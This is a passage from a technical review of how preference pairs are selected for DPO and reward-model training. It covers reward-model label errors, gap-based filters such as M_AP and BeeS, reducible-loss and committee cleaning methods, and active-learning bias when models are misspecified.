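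More recent tests found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates and, after limiting the influence of extreme items, found correlations of about 0.65 between different models' average errors on the same items. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, unlike what Kim and colleagues found for shared architecture. Picking a reward model from another developer may therefore do little to make its errors less like the policy's.

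These experiments compared models that answer questions, rather than a policy with the reward model that trains it. A reward model is also fitted to preference labels, which can give it errors that the policy lacks. The share of reward model mistakes that produce no gap is unknown, and measuring it would require human labels on pairs with small gaps as well as large ones.

### A wrong answer and a label check

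Direct evidence about labels at the top of a gap ranking is scarce. The mislabelled pair with a gap of 11.7 comes from a question about the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*. The prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and tells the model to reply "No answer" if the text does not say. It does not, and one answer correctly said so. The other was the single word "Impis", a Zulu term for bodies of armed men. The reward model scored "Impis" at 11.2 and the correct answer at 5.0, while the policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 and −3.4, respectively. The pair ranks low by M_AP, at 0.7 against a dataset average of about 1.3.

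Huang and colleagues read the example as evidence that a language model can score a better answer higher when the reward model does not. The reward model's mistake also resembles the bias against expressed doubt that Fein and colleagues measured. But the policy may have been right partly by accident. Its implicit reward is an average over tokens. Much of a fluent sentence is predictable from the words before it, which raises the average, but a one-word answer has no such easy tokens. In the pair about Tabasco sauce, the bare answer "1" also had a far lower implicit reward than the longer reply, −7.7 against −1.4. A policy that gives very short answers low scores will sometimes be right where the reward model is wrong, simply because the worse answer is short.

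In a larger check of the labels, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs by M+ and by M_AP, sampled 1,000 pairs, and asked GPT-4 which answer was better. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model notably more often on the pairs selected by M_AP than on those selected by M+, for both the Gemma and the Llama datasets. The simple model predicts this result for any k above zero, because M+ favours pairs on which the policy contradicts the label.

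The check compares M+ with M_AP, not with a random sample, so it doesn't show whether either selection contains more wrong labels than the dataset as a whole. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 can misjudge, but they argue that its agreement makes a wrong label less likely. How much less likely depends on how often GPT-4 and the reward model make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used language models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A judge that shares the reward model's errors would likewise approve some of that model's reversed labels.

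Liu, Khajavi and colleagues provide indirect evidence by measuring how corrections to the reward model affect the policy. They collected new judgements on answers where the policy and reward model strongly conflicted, refitted the reward model and trained the policy on its scores. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen answers. In the safety task, where lower scores mean safer answers, the policy scored 3.92 with the original reward model, −0.64 after random corrections and −2.90 after corrections to high-conflict answers. In the helpfulness task, where higher scores are better, the scores were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36, in the same order.

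Corrections thus helped more where the two models disagreed, as one would expect if the reward model made more of its mistakes there. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models on different data, so each had learned things the other had not. That makes disagreement more informative than it would be for a policy and a reward model that tend to make the same mistakes. The model that scored the final policies also supplied the new judgements in these runs, although the advantage over random selection remained when GPT-4o supplied them instead.

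### Pairs from the extremes of a ranking

Meng and colleagues paired the highest-scoring of several answers with the lowest-scoring one, which also selects for extreme scores. Before DPO training, the implicit margins are zero, so this pair has the largest gap available for the prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using more answers per prompt, which moves the extremes further apart. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 45.2% with 5 answers and 46.9% with 20, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

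To find the cause, they generated 200 answers per prompt, calculated the mean µ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores, and built pairs from different points in the distribution. With the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one, the win rate was 43.1% when the rejected answer was the lowest-scoring, 48.1% when it was the one closest to µ − 2σ, and 47.7% when it was an average answer. Replacing the highest-scoring answer with one near µ + 2σ made no difference. The three other models they tested also did better with a rejected answer near µ − 2σ than with the lowest-scoring one, by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

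Reward error may not be the explanation. The lowest of 200 scores is more likely than most to contain a large error, but so is the highest, and using the highest did no harm. The label is reversed only if the lowest-scoring answer is better than the highest-scoring one, which should be rare unless errors are heavy-tailed. Errors could be heavy-tailed at the bottom only, if the reward model severely underrates certain good answers, as it did with the correct reply about Zulu soldiers. Xiao and colleagues did not check the labels, so their results cannot rule this out.

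Their own explanation is overfitting. Pairs built from the two extremes reached the lowest training loss but gave worse results than pairs with a less extreme rejected answer. They argue that a very large difference in reward saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. This derivation doesn't work, because it substitutes the reward model's scores for the policy's implicit rewards in the DPO loss, and the implicit rewards start at zero for every pair. A more plausible version is that the worst of hundreds of answers has obvious faults, so the policy quickly learns to tell it apart from a good answer and gains little from doing so. In that case, the labels are right but the pairs are poor training material.

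A wrong score can also do no damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones, depending on the starting policy and how training changes it. It proves that a policy trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, can get stuck producing mediocre answers for a long time. A reward model that scores those answers too low can speed up progress by steering the policy away from them. The proof does not cover DPO on fixed pairs, where a reversed label always pushes the policy towards the worse of the two answers. Even there, the damage depends on which answers the reward model misjudges, as well as on the proportion of labels it reverses.

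## Can disagreement be used to remove wrong labels?

If reversed labels tend to produce large gaps, a large gap could be a reason to drop a pair instead of training on it. Whether that works depends on which model is compared with the reward model. M_AP uses the policy. Other methods use a small model trained for the purpose, a model fitted to separate data, or a committee of reward models.

### What M_AP filters out

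Huang and colleagues put absolute values into M_AP to keep reward model mistakes out of the training set. This works for some mistakes and not for others. Suppose that the policy has learned a pair's true margin T exactly, and that the reward model's error is E. The label is reversed if E has the opposite sign to T and is larger in size. The explicit margin is then |E| − |T|, the policy's margin has size |T|, and

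M_AP = (|E| − |T|) − |T| = |E| − 2|T|.

M+ gives the same pair a score of |E|. For a pair with a correct label and an overstated margin, both scores are |E|.

M_AP removes labels that reverse a strong human preference, which would do the most damage in training, unless the error is very large. It keeps mild reversals and overstated margins. In the worked pair, the true margin is −0.8 and the error is 2.9, so M+ is 2.9 and M_AP is 1.3. If the true margin were −2 with the same error, people would choose the rejected answer 88% of the time, and M_AP would fall to −1.1, low enough to exclude the pair from almost any selection. If the true margin were −0.1, people would be nearly indifferent, and M_AP would be 2.7, almost as high as for an overstated margin with the same error. With a true margin of −2 and an error of 7, M_AP is 3, so the pair is kept despite the strong human preference.

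The protection depends on how much of the true margin the policy has learned. If it has learned a fraction k, the score of a reversed pair is |E| − (1 + k)|T|. At k = 0 this is |E| − |T|, the explicit margin, so a policy that has learned none of the true margin gives no protection. Multiplying the implicit margin by a larger factor strengthens the protection, but it also lowers the scores of correctly labelled pairs that the policy has only partly learned.

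M_AP ignores the direction of the policy's preference, so it drops pairs where the policy strongly agrees with the label as well as pairs where the policy strongly disagrees. A filter for wrong labels would treat the two cases differently.

### Requiring two margins to agree

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, do use the direction. Their method, BeeS, ranks a pair highly when the explicit and implicit margins both favour the labelled answer, which is nearly the reverse of gap selection. It first turns each margin into a probability that the label is right, on a linear scale that runs from 0 at a chosen lower limit to 1 at a chosen upper limit. It then combines the two probabilities p and q:

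P = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This amounts to multiplying odds. Two margins that each give a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, combine to 16 to 1, or 94%. If one gives 80% and the other 10%, the result is 31%. A margin at or below the lower limit gives a probability of zero and normally rules out the pair, however large the other margin is.

Multiplying the odds is valid if both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand and the two margins are independent given which answer is better. If the two sources always made the same mistakes, agreement between them would justify only 80% confidence, not 94%.

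Deng and colleagues found that a reward model's explicit margins correlated only weakly with a small policy's implicit margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. They take this as a reason to combine the two, but the weak correlation is poor evidence that the errors are independent. Two accurate measures of the same preference would correlate strongly, so a weak correlation suggests that at least one of them is inaccurate. Implicit margins from a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model correlated strongly, so using both in the formula would largely count the same evidence twice.

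Unlike in gap selection, the reward model in these experiments had not supplied the labels, so its margin could conflict with them. To compute the implicit margin, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. This takes little compute, but any systematic error in the labels can also enter the model meant to detect it.

They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 6,000 selected pairs, about 10% of the data. They used both the original UltraFeedback and a version in which the Llama model wrote the answers and another reward model labelled them. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%) for the base model (after supervised fine-tuning) and the instruction-tuned model.

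| Training pairs | Original data, base | Original data, instruct | Llama answers, base | Llama answers, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points, but it beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3. Its main advantage is reliability, because a developer would not know in advance which single margin to trust. The implicit margin worked better on the original data, and the explicit margin worked better on the Llama answers.

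In the theoretical argument behind BeeS, random errors make labels less consistent, so a model fitted to them learns margins that are too small. Selecting pairs with large measured margins favours pairs whose margins are overstated by chance, which makes the learned margins larger. Deng and colleagues rely on this inflation to offset the shrinkage. Their argument does not ensure that the two effects cancel, and they call techniques such as regularisation or early stopping indispensable.

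### Subtracting the loss of a second model

Supervised learning has an older version of the same problem. A classifier has a high loss on an example when it has not yet learned it, but also when the label is wrong. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, separate the two cases by subtraction:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a model trained on held-out data.

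The held-out data are examples set aside from training, and the second model's loss is called the irreducible loss. An example that the current model already knows has a low loss, so the difference between the two losses is small. An example with a random wrong label has a high loss under both models, because nothing in the held-out data would lead a model to predict that label, so the difference is again small. The difference is large only if the second model could predict the label and the current model could not.

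The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The aim is to choose the example that, once learned, would make the held-out labels most probable. Learning an example raises the log probability of the held-out labels by the same amount that learning the held-out data raises the log probability of that example's label. The second quantity takes much less compute to calculate, since it requires one extra model instead of a training run for every candidate. In practice, Mindermann and colleagues train that model once, on the held-out data alone, and it can be much smaller than the model it helps to train.

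To test the method, they gave 10% of the images in several datasets random wrong labels. At each step, the method drew a large batch and trained on the tenth of it with the highest score. Selecting by loss alone, which means training on the examples the model gets most wrong, picked far more wrong labels than random sampling. An earlier workshop paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), had also reported that the highest-loss examples were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the final accuracy was 28% with selection by loss, 85% with random sampling and 91% with selection by reducible loss. With clean labels, selection by loss did slightly better than random sampling (90% against 87%), and selection by reducible loss again reached 91%.

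The second model can be fairly inaccurate and still speed up training. On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs with labels collected from the web, it reached only 62% accuracy, but the main model reached 69% in 2 passes through the data, compared with 30 under random sampling.

For preference pairs, the loss is −log σ(margin). The second model's source determines whether subtracting its loss from the policy's gives wrong labels a low rank. If the second model is the reward model that supplied the label, its margin in favour of that label is always positive, so its loss is always below 0.69 and can never indicate that the label is wrong. On the mislabelled pair about *Zulu Dawn*, the policy's loss is 5.5 and the reward model's is 0.002, so the reducible loss is about 5.5 and the pair would rank near the top. If the second model was instead fitted to human choices and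 has learned the true margin of −0.8 in the worked pair, its loss on the reversed label is 1.17. The policy's loss is 0.44, so the reducible loss is −0.73 and the pair ranks low.

A held-out set labelled by the same reward model would expose random errors, because a model can't predict them, but it would not expose systematic ones. If the reward model consistently prefers longer answers, the second model learns this preference from the held-out labels, so it predicts the resulting wrong labels and assigns them a low irreducible loss. The 10% noise in the image experiments was random, so those results provide little evidence about systematic errors.

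In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the subtraction to preference pairs. They began with a measure called influence, which takes more computation and estimates how much a training step on one pair would reduce the loss on a validation set. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero. Training on the highest third improved some pairs but made many others worse. The middle third worked best, which they attribute to errors in the validation labels.

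Computing influence took ten hours even for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that take five minutes to compute. One is the difference between the policy's loss and the loss of a model trained on the validation set, and the other is the policy's implicit margin. Their method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both scores, so it discards pairs where the policy strongly contradicts the label as well as pairs the policy has clearly learned.

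With Llama-3.1-8B, the method kept 64% of the data. On AlpacaEval, the resulting policy beat the starting model 87.1% of the time, compared with 80.9% for M_AP and 78.4% for the full dataset. With Qwen3-8B, the method and M_AP scored within about half a point of each other on three of four benchmarks. The validation set was a roughly random fifth of the same dataset, so this method also cannot detect an error shared by all the labels.

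Zhang and colleagues also trained on the discarded pairs alone. The resulting Llama policy still beat the starting model 61.2% of the time on AlpacaEval. If most of the discarded labels had been reversed, training on them should have made the policy worse than the starting model, so the filter probably removed many pairs with correct labels.

### Committees of reward models

Labels can also be checked against a group of reward models that were not used to produce them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares this approach with others in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO, and scored the resulting policies' answers with a reward model that none of the methods had used.

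Their committee consisted of six publicly available reward models. Each voted against a label if it scored the rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li tested both removing pairs and flipping their labels, first when at least four models voted against the label and then only when all six did. They also used eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself with different random seeds, to remove the pairs with the lowest average margin. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

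| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Eight models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Six public models, majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six public models, majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
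| Six public models, unanimous, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average score of all 13 methods on every dataset. The eight models trained on the dataset did worse, even though Yeh and Li reported their best result across four removal rates. We would expect this if independence matters more than the number of models, since models that differ only in their random seeds learn the same systematic errors from the same labels.

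A committee of models separates wrong labels from correct ones better when its members make independent mistakes. If six models each order 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority votes against 74% of the wrong labels and only 7% of the correct ones. If all six make the same mistakes, they still vote against 70% of the wrong labels, but also against 30% of the correct ones. If they make the same mistakes as the reward model that supplied the labels, they catch none of its errors. The overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues measured puts real committees somewhere between these cases.

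Flipping the labels of marked pairs usually worked worse than removing the pairs. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs the committee had marked in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so flipping the label corrects nothing. Some marked pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

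The results call for caution, because label quality alone can hardly explain those on PKU-SafeRLHF. Unanimous removal roughly halved the average score there, while majority removal, which removes all the same pairs and more, raised it by a third. Majority removal also helped less consistently with other base models, raising the average score in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Yeh and Li point out that without verified labels they cannot say how many of the removed labels were wrong. The reward model that scored the policies may also share the committee's preferences, in which case agreement with the committee would by itself raise the score.

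### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Pairs are hard for the policy when it disagrees with their labels, so whether to use these filters is part of a wider dispute about whether easy or hard pairs make better training data.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for training on easy pairs. They split UltraFeedback into random halves, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. After three such splits, they averaged each pair's losses, kept the 50% of pairs with the lowest average, and trained on them from easiest to hardest. This method, Selective DPO, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The gains came mainly from excluding the hard pairs, and the training order mattered little.

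Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and that wrong labels are not the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs brought no improvement. But flipping a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 30% of the hard labels and 5% of the others were wrong, hard pairs would be six times as likely to be mislabelled, yet flipping them all would leave 70% of them wrong. Gao and colleagues also ran this test on a small dataset known for its quality, whereas the harm from hard pairs was greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels. In a second test, on UltraFeedback, they used the reward model ArmoRM to choose individual labels to flip and gained less than one point. This is better evidence for their view, though its strength depends on how many of the errors ArmoRM could detect.

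Qi and colleagues argue for selecting hard pairs and keep the 10% with the lowest signed implicit margins. They compute the margins with one model and train another. In their DPO experiments on four datasets, training on the selected pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on a random 10%. They also report better results than a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues. However, they describe that baseline as selecting for large policy margins and low reward model uncertainty, which is not how Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO works.

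Deng and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a similar selection. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins. It won 37.0% of comparisons with a fixed baseline, while a model trained on random pairs won 82.9%. Models trained on the most negative pairs also did much worse than those trained on random pairs on two other datasets. The training loss on the negative pairs fell as quickly as on the pairs with the largest positive margins. A model therefore learns reversed preferences easily, and learning a label quickly doesn't show that the label is right.

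The two studies used different models to compute the margins, but their results may also conflict partly because of how many of the lowest-margin pairs they selected. The 2,000 pairs were about 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%. Their results on SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, fit this explanation. Reward models trained on the lowest 10% of margins scored 70.6% on the RewardBench benchmark, but those trained on the lowest 5% scored 62.8%. A shortage of data probably didn't cause the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on about 6,000 selected UltraFeedback pairs scored 73.3%. Many of the pairs with the most negative margins may have wrong or misleading labels, which a wider selection dilutes with useful pairs.

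Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from label quality in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026). They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and called a pair easy if the oracle's scores for the two answers were far apart. Easy pairs gave better results than hard ones for training reward models, DPO, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The advantage was largest for small base models and persisted when they added noise to the reward estimates. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. Lin, Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ordinary reward models in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025).

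Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard". With an oracle, a hard pair has a small true margin, so it is a near-tie between two almost equally good answers. A low implicit margin or a high held-out loss can indicate a near-tie, a wrong label, or a large true margin that the model has not learned. The oracle results are good evidence against selecting near-ties. The results of Deng and colleagues are good evidence against selecting pairs with the most negative implicit margins when a small, briefly trained model computes those margins. Neither result is evidence against selecting pairs with a large true margin that the policy has yet to learn, the kind of pair gap selection is meant to find.

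### The cost of trusting the policy

Any filter that treats the policy's disagreement as a sign of a wrong label also removes correct labels on pairs that the policy gets wrong. If the reward model and the policy make mistakes independently, then with the accuracies from *RMGAP*, dropping every pair on which they disagree removes 48% of the data but lowers the share of wrong labels only from 32% to 27%. The correct labels that remain are all on pairs that the policy already orders correctly, so none of the remaining pairs can directly correct a wrong preference.

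A better policy makes the filter far more effective. With a policy that is right 90% of the time, the same filter lowers the share of wrong labels from 32% to 5%, but it still discards every correct label that contradicts the policy.

Gao and colleagues provide evidence that such losses matter. They sorted preference pairs from easy to hard and trained Qwen models of three sizes on different shares of them. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. The larger model therefore benefited from pairs that a filter tuned for the smaller one would have removed. A developer who reuses an old threshold with a stronger policy will probably discard useful pairs.

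Some groups may also lose more data than others. Mindermann and colleagues warn that selection by reducible loss could neglect minority groups, because rare examples have little effect on the loss over held-out data. In one test, they kept all the images from 20 classes but only 6% of those from the others. Their method selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random sampling did. The same could happen with unusual prompts or minority preferences, which a policy is also more likely to get wrong.

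No formula that uses only the two margins can reliably distinguish useful corrections from wrong labels. If the explicit margin is 3 and the implicit margin is −3, the pair could correct a serious error (if the true margin is 3) or have a reversed label (if the true margin is −3). M+ scores the pair 6 in both cases, and M_AP scores it 0. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the two models, such as a person's judgement of the two answers.

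## What has active learning found about selected samples and wrong models?

Active learning researchers have found that a model trained on selected examples can perform worse than one trained on random examples, even when every label is right. Some of the danger in gap selection therefore comes from the selection itself and would remain even if the reward model made no mistakes.

### A group that the learner never samples

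Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example with points on a line. The points form four groups that hold, from left to right, 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The learner has to choose a threshold and label everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. The true labels are negative in the first group, positive in the second, negative in the left half of the third, positive in the right half of the third, and positive in the fourth.

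The learner fits a threshold to a few random labels, then repeatedly queries the label of the point closest to its threshold. If the starting labels all come from the two large groups, the threshold lands in the third group, near the middle of the line, and so does every later query. The learner converges on the point where the third group changes from negative to positive. That threshold misclassifies the whole second group, an error of 5%. A threshold to the left of the second group would misclassify only half of the third group, an error of 2.5%. The learner never finds that threshold, even with infinitely many labels, because it never queries the second group.

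This is a case of sampling bias, the difference between the selected examples and the population they came from. Ten random starting labels miss a group of this size 60% of the time, and fifty miss it 8% of the time. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in data with many dimensions, where a small group can go unnoticed in more places.

A more cautious learner avoids the mistake. It can keep every threshold that is still plausible given the labels so far and ask about any point on which those thresholds disagree, as Dasgupta explains in the survey *Two faces of active learning*. In the example, thresholds on both sides of the second group remain plausible, so the learner asks about it. Because of this caution, the learner saves fewer labels when no threshold fits the data perfectly.

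Dasgupta and Hsu's example depends on that condition. If the true labels changed only once along the line, the labels near the change would determine all the others, and ignoring distant points would do no harm.

### Correct labels and a model that cannot fit them

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line through the origin, y = ax. Least squares sets a to the average of x³ divided by the average of x² in the training data. If the data cover the range evenly, these averages are 1/4 and 1/3, so a is 0.75. The mean squared error over the range is then 0.0125, the lowest possible for a line through the origin.

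If all the training data lie between 0.9 and 1, the slope becomes 0.952 and the error over the full range roughly doubles, to 0.026. More data from the same interval would not reduce this error, because 0.952 is the slope that infinitely many exact labels would give. The larger error is also not visible in the training data, since between 0.9 and 1 the new line has an error of only 0.0008, compared with 0.038 for the line fitted to the full range. Outside that interval, at x = 0.5, the new line predicts 0.476, but the true value is 0.25.

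An active learner has good reason to pick points with a large x. When labels are noisy, the variance of the estimated slope is proportional to 1/Σx², so these points reduce it the most. If the model were y = ax², which can fit the truth, data from any part of the range would lead to the right answer, and selection would only speed up learning.

For the straight line, selection gives a lower error than random sampling at first, but a higher one later. Suppose the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1. After ten labels, the expected error is about 0.12 with random points and 0.06 with points selected from [0.9, 1]. The errors are equal at about 50 labels, and after 1,000 they are 0.014 with random points and 0.026 with selected ones. Selection could therefore look better in a short trial even though random sampling would be more accurate with more data.

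### From linear regression to preference experiments

*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) derives this trade-off for linear regression in general. The error of a fitted model has a variance part, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of labels n grows, and a bias part. Standard selection rules minimise the variance and assume that the bias is zero. If the model is misspecified, selection creates a bias that does not shrink with n. Sugiyama shows that the standard rule is justified only if δ, the size of the part of the truth that the model cannot represent, is small compared with 1/√n, so the model has to be closer to correct as the learner collects more labels.

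In a simulation, Sugiyama fitted a quadratic curve to 100 noisy points from 1 − x + x² + δx³. The standard rule chose how widely to spread the training points, while random sampling drew them from the test population. The table gives the average test error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Cubic term δ | Standard selection rule | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 2.60 |
| 0.04 | 3.27 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 303 | 6.87 |

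When the model was correct, selection halved the error. Selection already did somewhat worse than random sampling at a δ of 0.04, where the true curve looks almost the same as a quadratic, and at a δ of 0.5 its error was 44 times as large. The effect was much milder on eight standard data sets, where the same rule did better than random sampling on three and no better on five. Sugiyama's own method, which weights the examples to correct for the selection, beat random sampling on all eight.

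Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (2006), extended the analysis to a family of models that includes logistic regression. As labels accumulate, the fitted parameters converge to the values that fit the population best if the model is correct or if weights restore the population's proportions. Otherwise, they usually converge to different values. In simulations with two-dimensional data and up to 100 labels, all three common selection rules that Bach tested did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong parameters. One of these rules picks the point about which the classifier is most uncertain. It may have failed because, by Bach's estimates, adding the correct labels for some of the most uncertain points would make the classifier worse on average.

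In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied a selection rule that scientists often use to plan experiments. It picks the input with the highest expected information gain, the one whose label should most narrow the range of plausible parameter values. When they fitted straight lines to data from quadratic curves, this rule led to worse predictions than random sampling, and the excess error grew with the degree of misspecification.

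In linear regression, the active learning rule chooses inputs without using the labels, so it would have picked the same inputs if the model had been correct. The harm came from fitting a wrong model to an unrepresentative sample, whereas Sloman and colleagues had expected a misspecified model to do harm by misjudging which inputs were informative. They saw the same pattern when they only restricted the range of inputs, so a sample does not have to come from active learning to cause this problem.

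Sloman and colleagues' last experiment is close to preference learning. A simulated person repeatedly chose between keeping what they had and taking a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner could ask about 200 such gambles. Its model assumed that people maximise expected utility. When the simulated person did so, selection reached the best fit faster than random sampling. When the person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, selection led to less accurate predictions than random sampling after 100 questions, averaged over 1,000 simulations. Sloman and colleagues reduced the harm by having the model assume that choices are noisier than they are, but the model then learns less from each answer.

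### Three sources of error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a trained model into three parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best model in the class, as measured on the population of interest, and f̂ for the model that training produces. With averages over that population, the mean squared error of f̂ is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

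The misspecification term, E[(f̄ − f*)²], is the error that remains even in the best available model, so no choice of training data can change it. The estimation term, E[(f̂ − f̄)²], measures how far the trained model is from that best model. The remaining term is positive when these two errors point in the same direction, which amplifies the total error, and negative when they point in opposite directions, an effect Tang and colleagues call de-amplification.

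For the line trained on [0.9, 1], the misspecification term is 0.0125, the estimation term is 0.0136 and the amplification term is zero. The amplification term is always zero for linear models fitted by least squares, because the errors of the best such model are uncorrelated with any change in predictions that comes from adjusting its coefficients. Earlier analyses of linear regression could therefore leave this term out.

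The amplification term can reduce error, as in a case with only two available models. Suppose a population contains two questions in equal numbers and the true answer to both is 0. One model answers 1 and 0, for a mean squared error of 0.5. The other answers 0 and 1.2, for an error of 0.72. If the training data come mostly from the first question, training picks the second model. The misspecification term is 0.5, the estimation term is 1.22 and the amplification term is −1, which add up to 0.72. The trained model differs from the best one partly because it gets the first question right, so the difference adds only 0.22 to the error instead of 1.22. De-amplification can at most cancel the estimation term, because otherwise the trained model would be better than the best available one.

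Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error, proportional to the largest ratio between how common an input is in the population and how common it is in the training data. For the line trained on [0.9, 1], inputs below 0.9 never appear in the training data, so this ratio is infinite and the limit is too. The same is true of any rule that keeps only the pairs above a cut-off, such as the top 40% by M_AP.

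### A selection rule for misspecified models

Based on this analysis, Tang and colleagues propose a rule called R-IDeA, which scores each candidate input by multiplying three factors:

information gain × (1 − λ · D_new / D_old) × σ(|f̂ − g| − τ).

The first factor is the expected information gain. In the second, D_old measures the distance between the inputs chosen so far and the population, and D_new is that distance after adding the candidate. This factor favours inputs that make the sample more representative, and λ sets its strength. In the third, g is a second model that stands in for the unknown best model f̄. It is trained to fit the labels collected so far while staying at least τ away from the predictions of f̂. This factor favours inputs on which g and f̂ disagree by more than τ.

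The third factor is meant to find inputs where the estimation error and the misspecification error have the same sign. The two errors add up there, so a label that reduces the estimation error should help most. Tang and colleagues argue that a large enough difference between the trained model f̂ and the best model f̄ guarantees the same sign, but their proof overlooks a case. If the truth is 0, f̄ predicts −1 and f̂ predicts 10, then the estimation error is 11 and the misspecification error is −1. In practice, the factor selects for disagreement between two models, much as gap selection does. Unlike gap selection, R-IDeA then obtains a label from the true process, which can show that either model is wrong.

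The experiments compared R-IDeA with random sampling, with information gain alone, and with R-I, a version that leaves out the third factor. In one, the learner fitted a straight line to 10 noisy points from the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x², with x between −4 and 4. In another, it estimated the locations of two sound sources from 30 measurements, using wrong values for their strength and the background level. In the third, it chose when to take 10 blood samples over 24 hours to estimate how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug, using a model with two absorption rates when the true process had one. R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three.

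The straight-line experiment can be checked by hand. No line can have an error below 5.7 on that curve. The most informative points for fitting a line are the two ends of the range, and a line through the curve at −4 and 4 has an error of 34. This explains why selection by information gain alone did worse than random sampling. But the amplification term is zero because the model is linear, so de-amplification cannot explain why R-IDeA beat R-I there. R-IDeA must have reduced the estimation error in some other way.

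De-amplification may have played a part in the other two experiments, whose models are not linear. R-IDeA had the lowest error in both even though its samples were the least representative, so representativeness cannot be the whole explanation. The results also depend on the settings, and R-IDeA did worse than random sampling in the drug experiment with λ at 0.25 and in the sound experiment with λ at 1. Tang and colleagues have no systematic way to choose λ and τ, so the rule is hard to rely on in a new problem.

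### Examples that the model cannot learn

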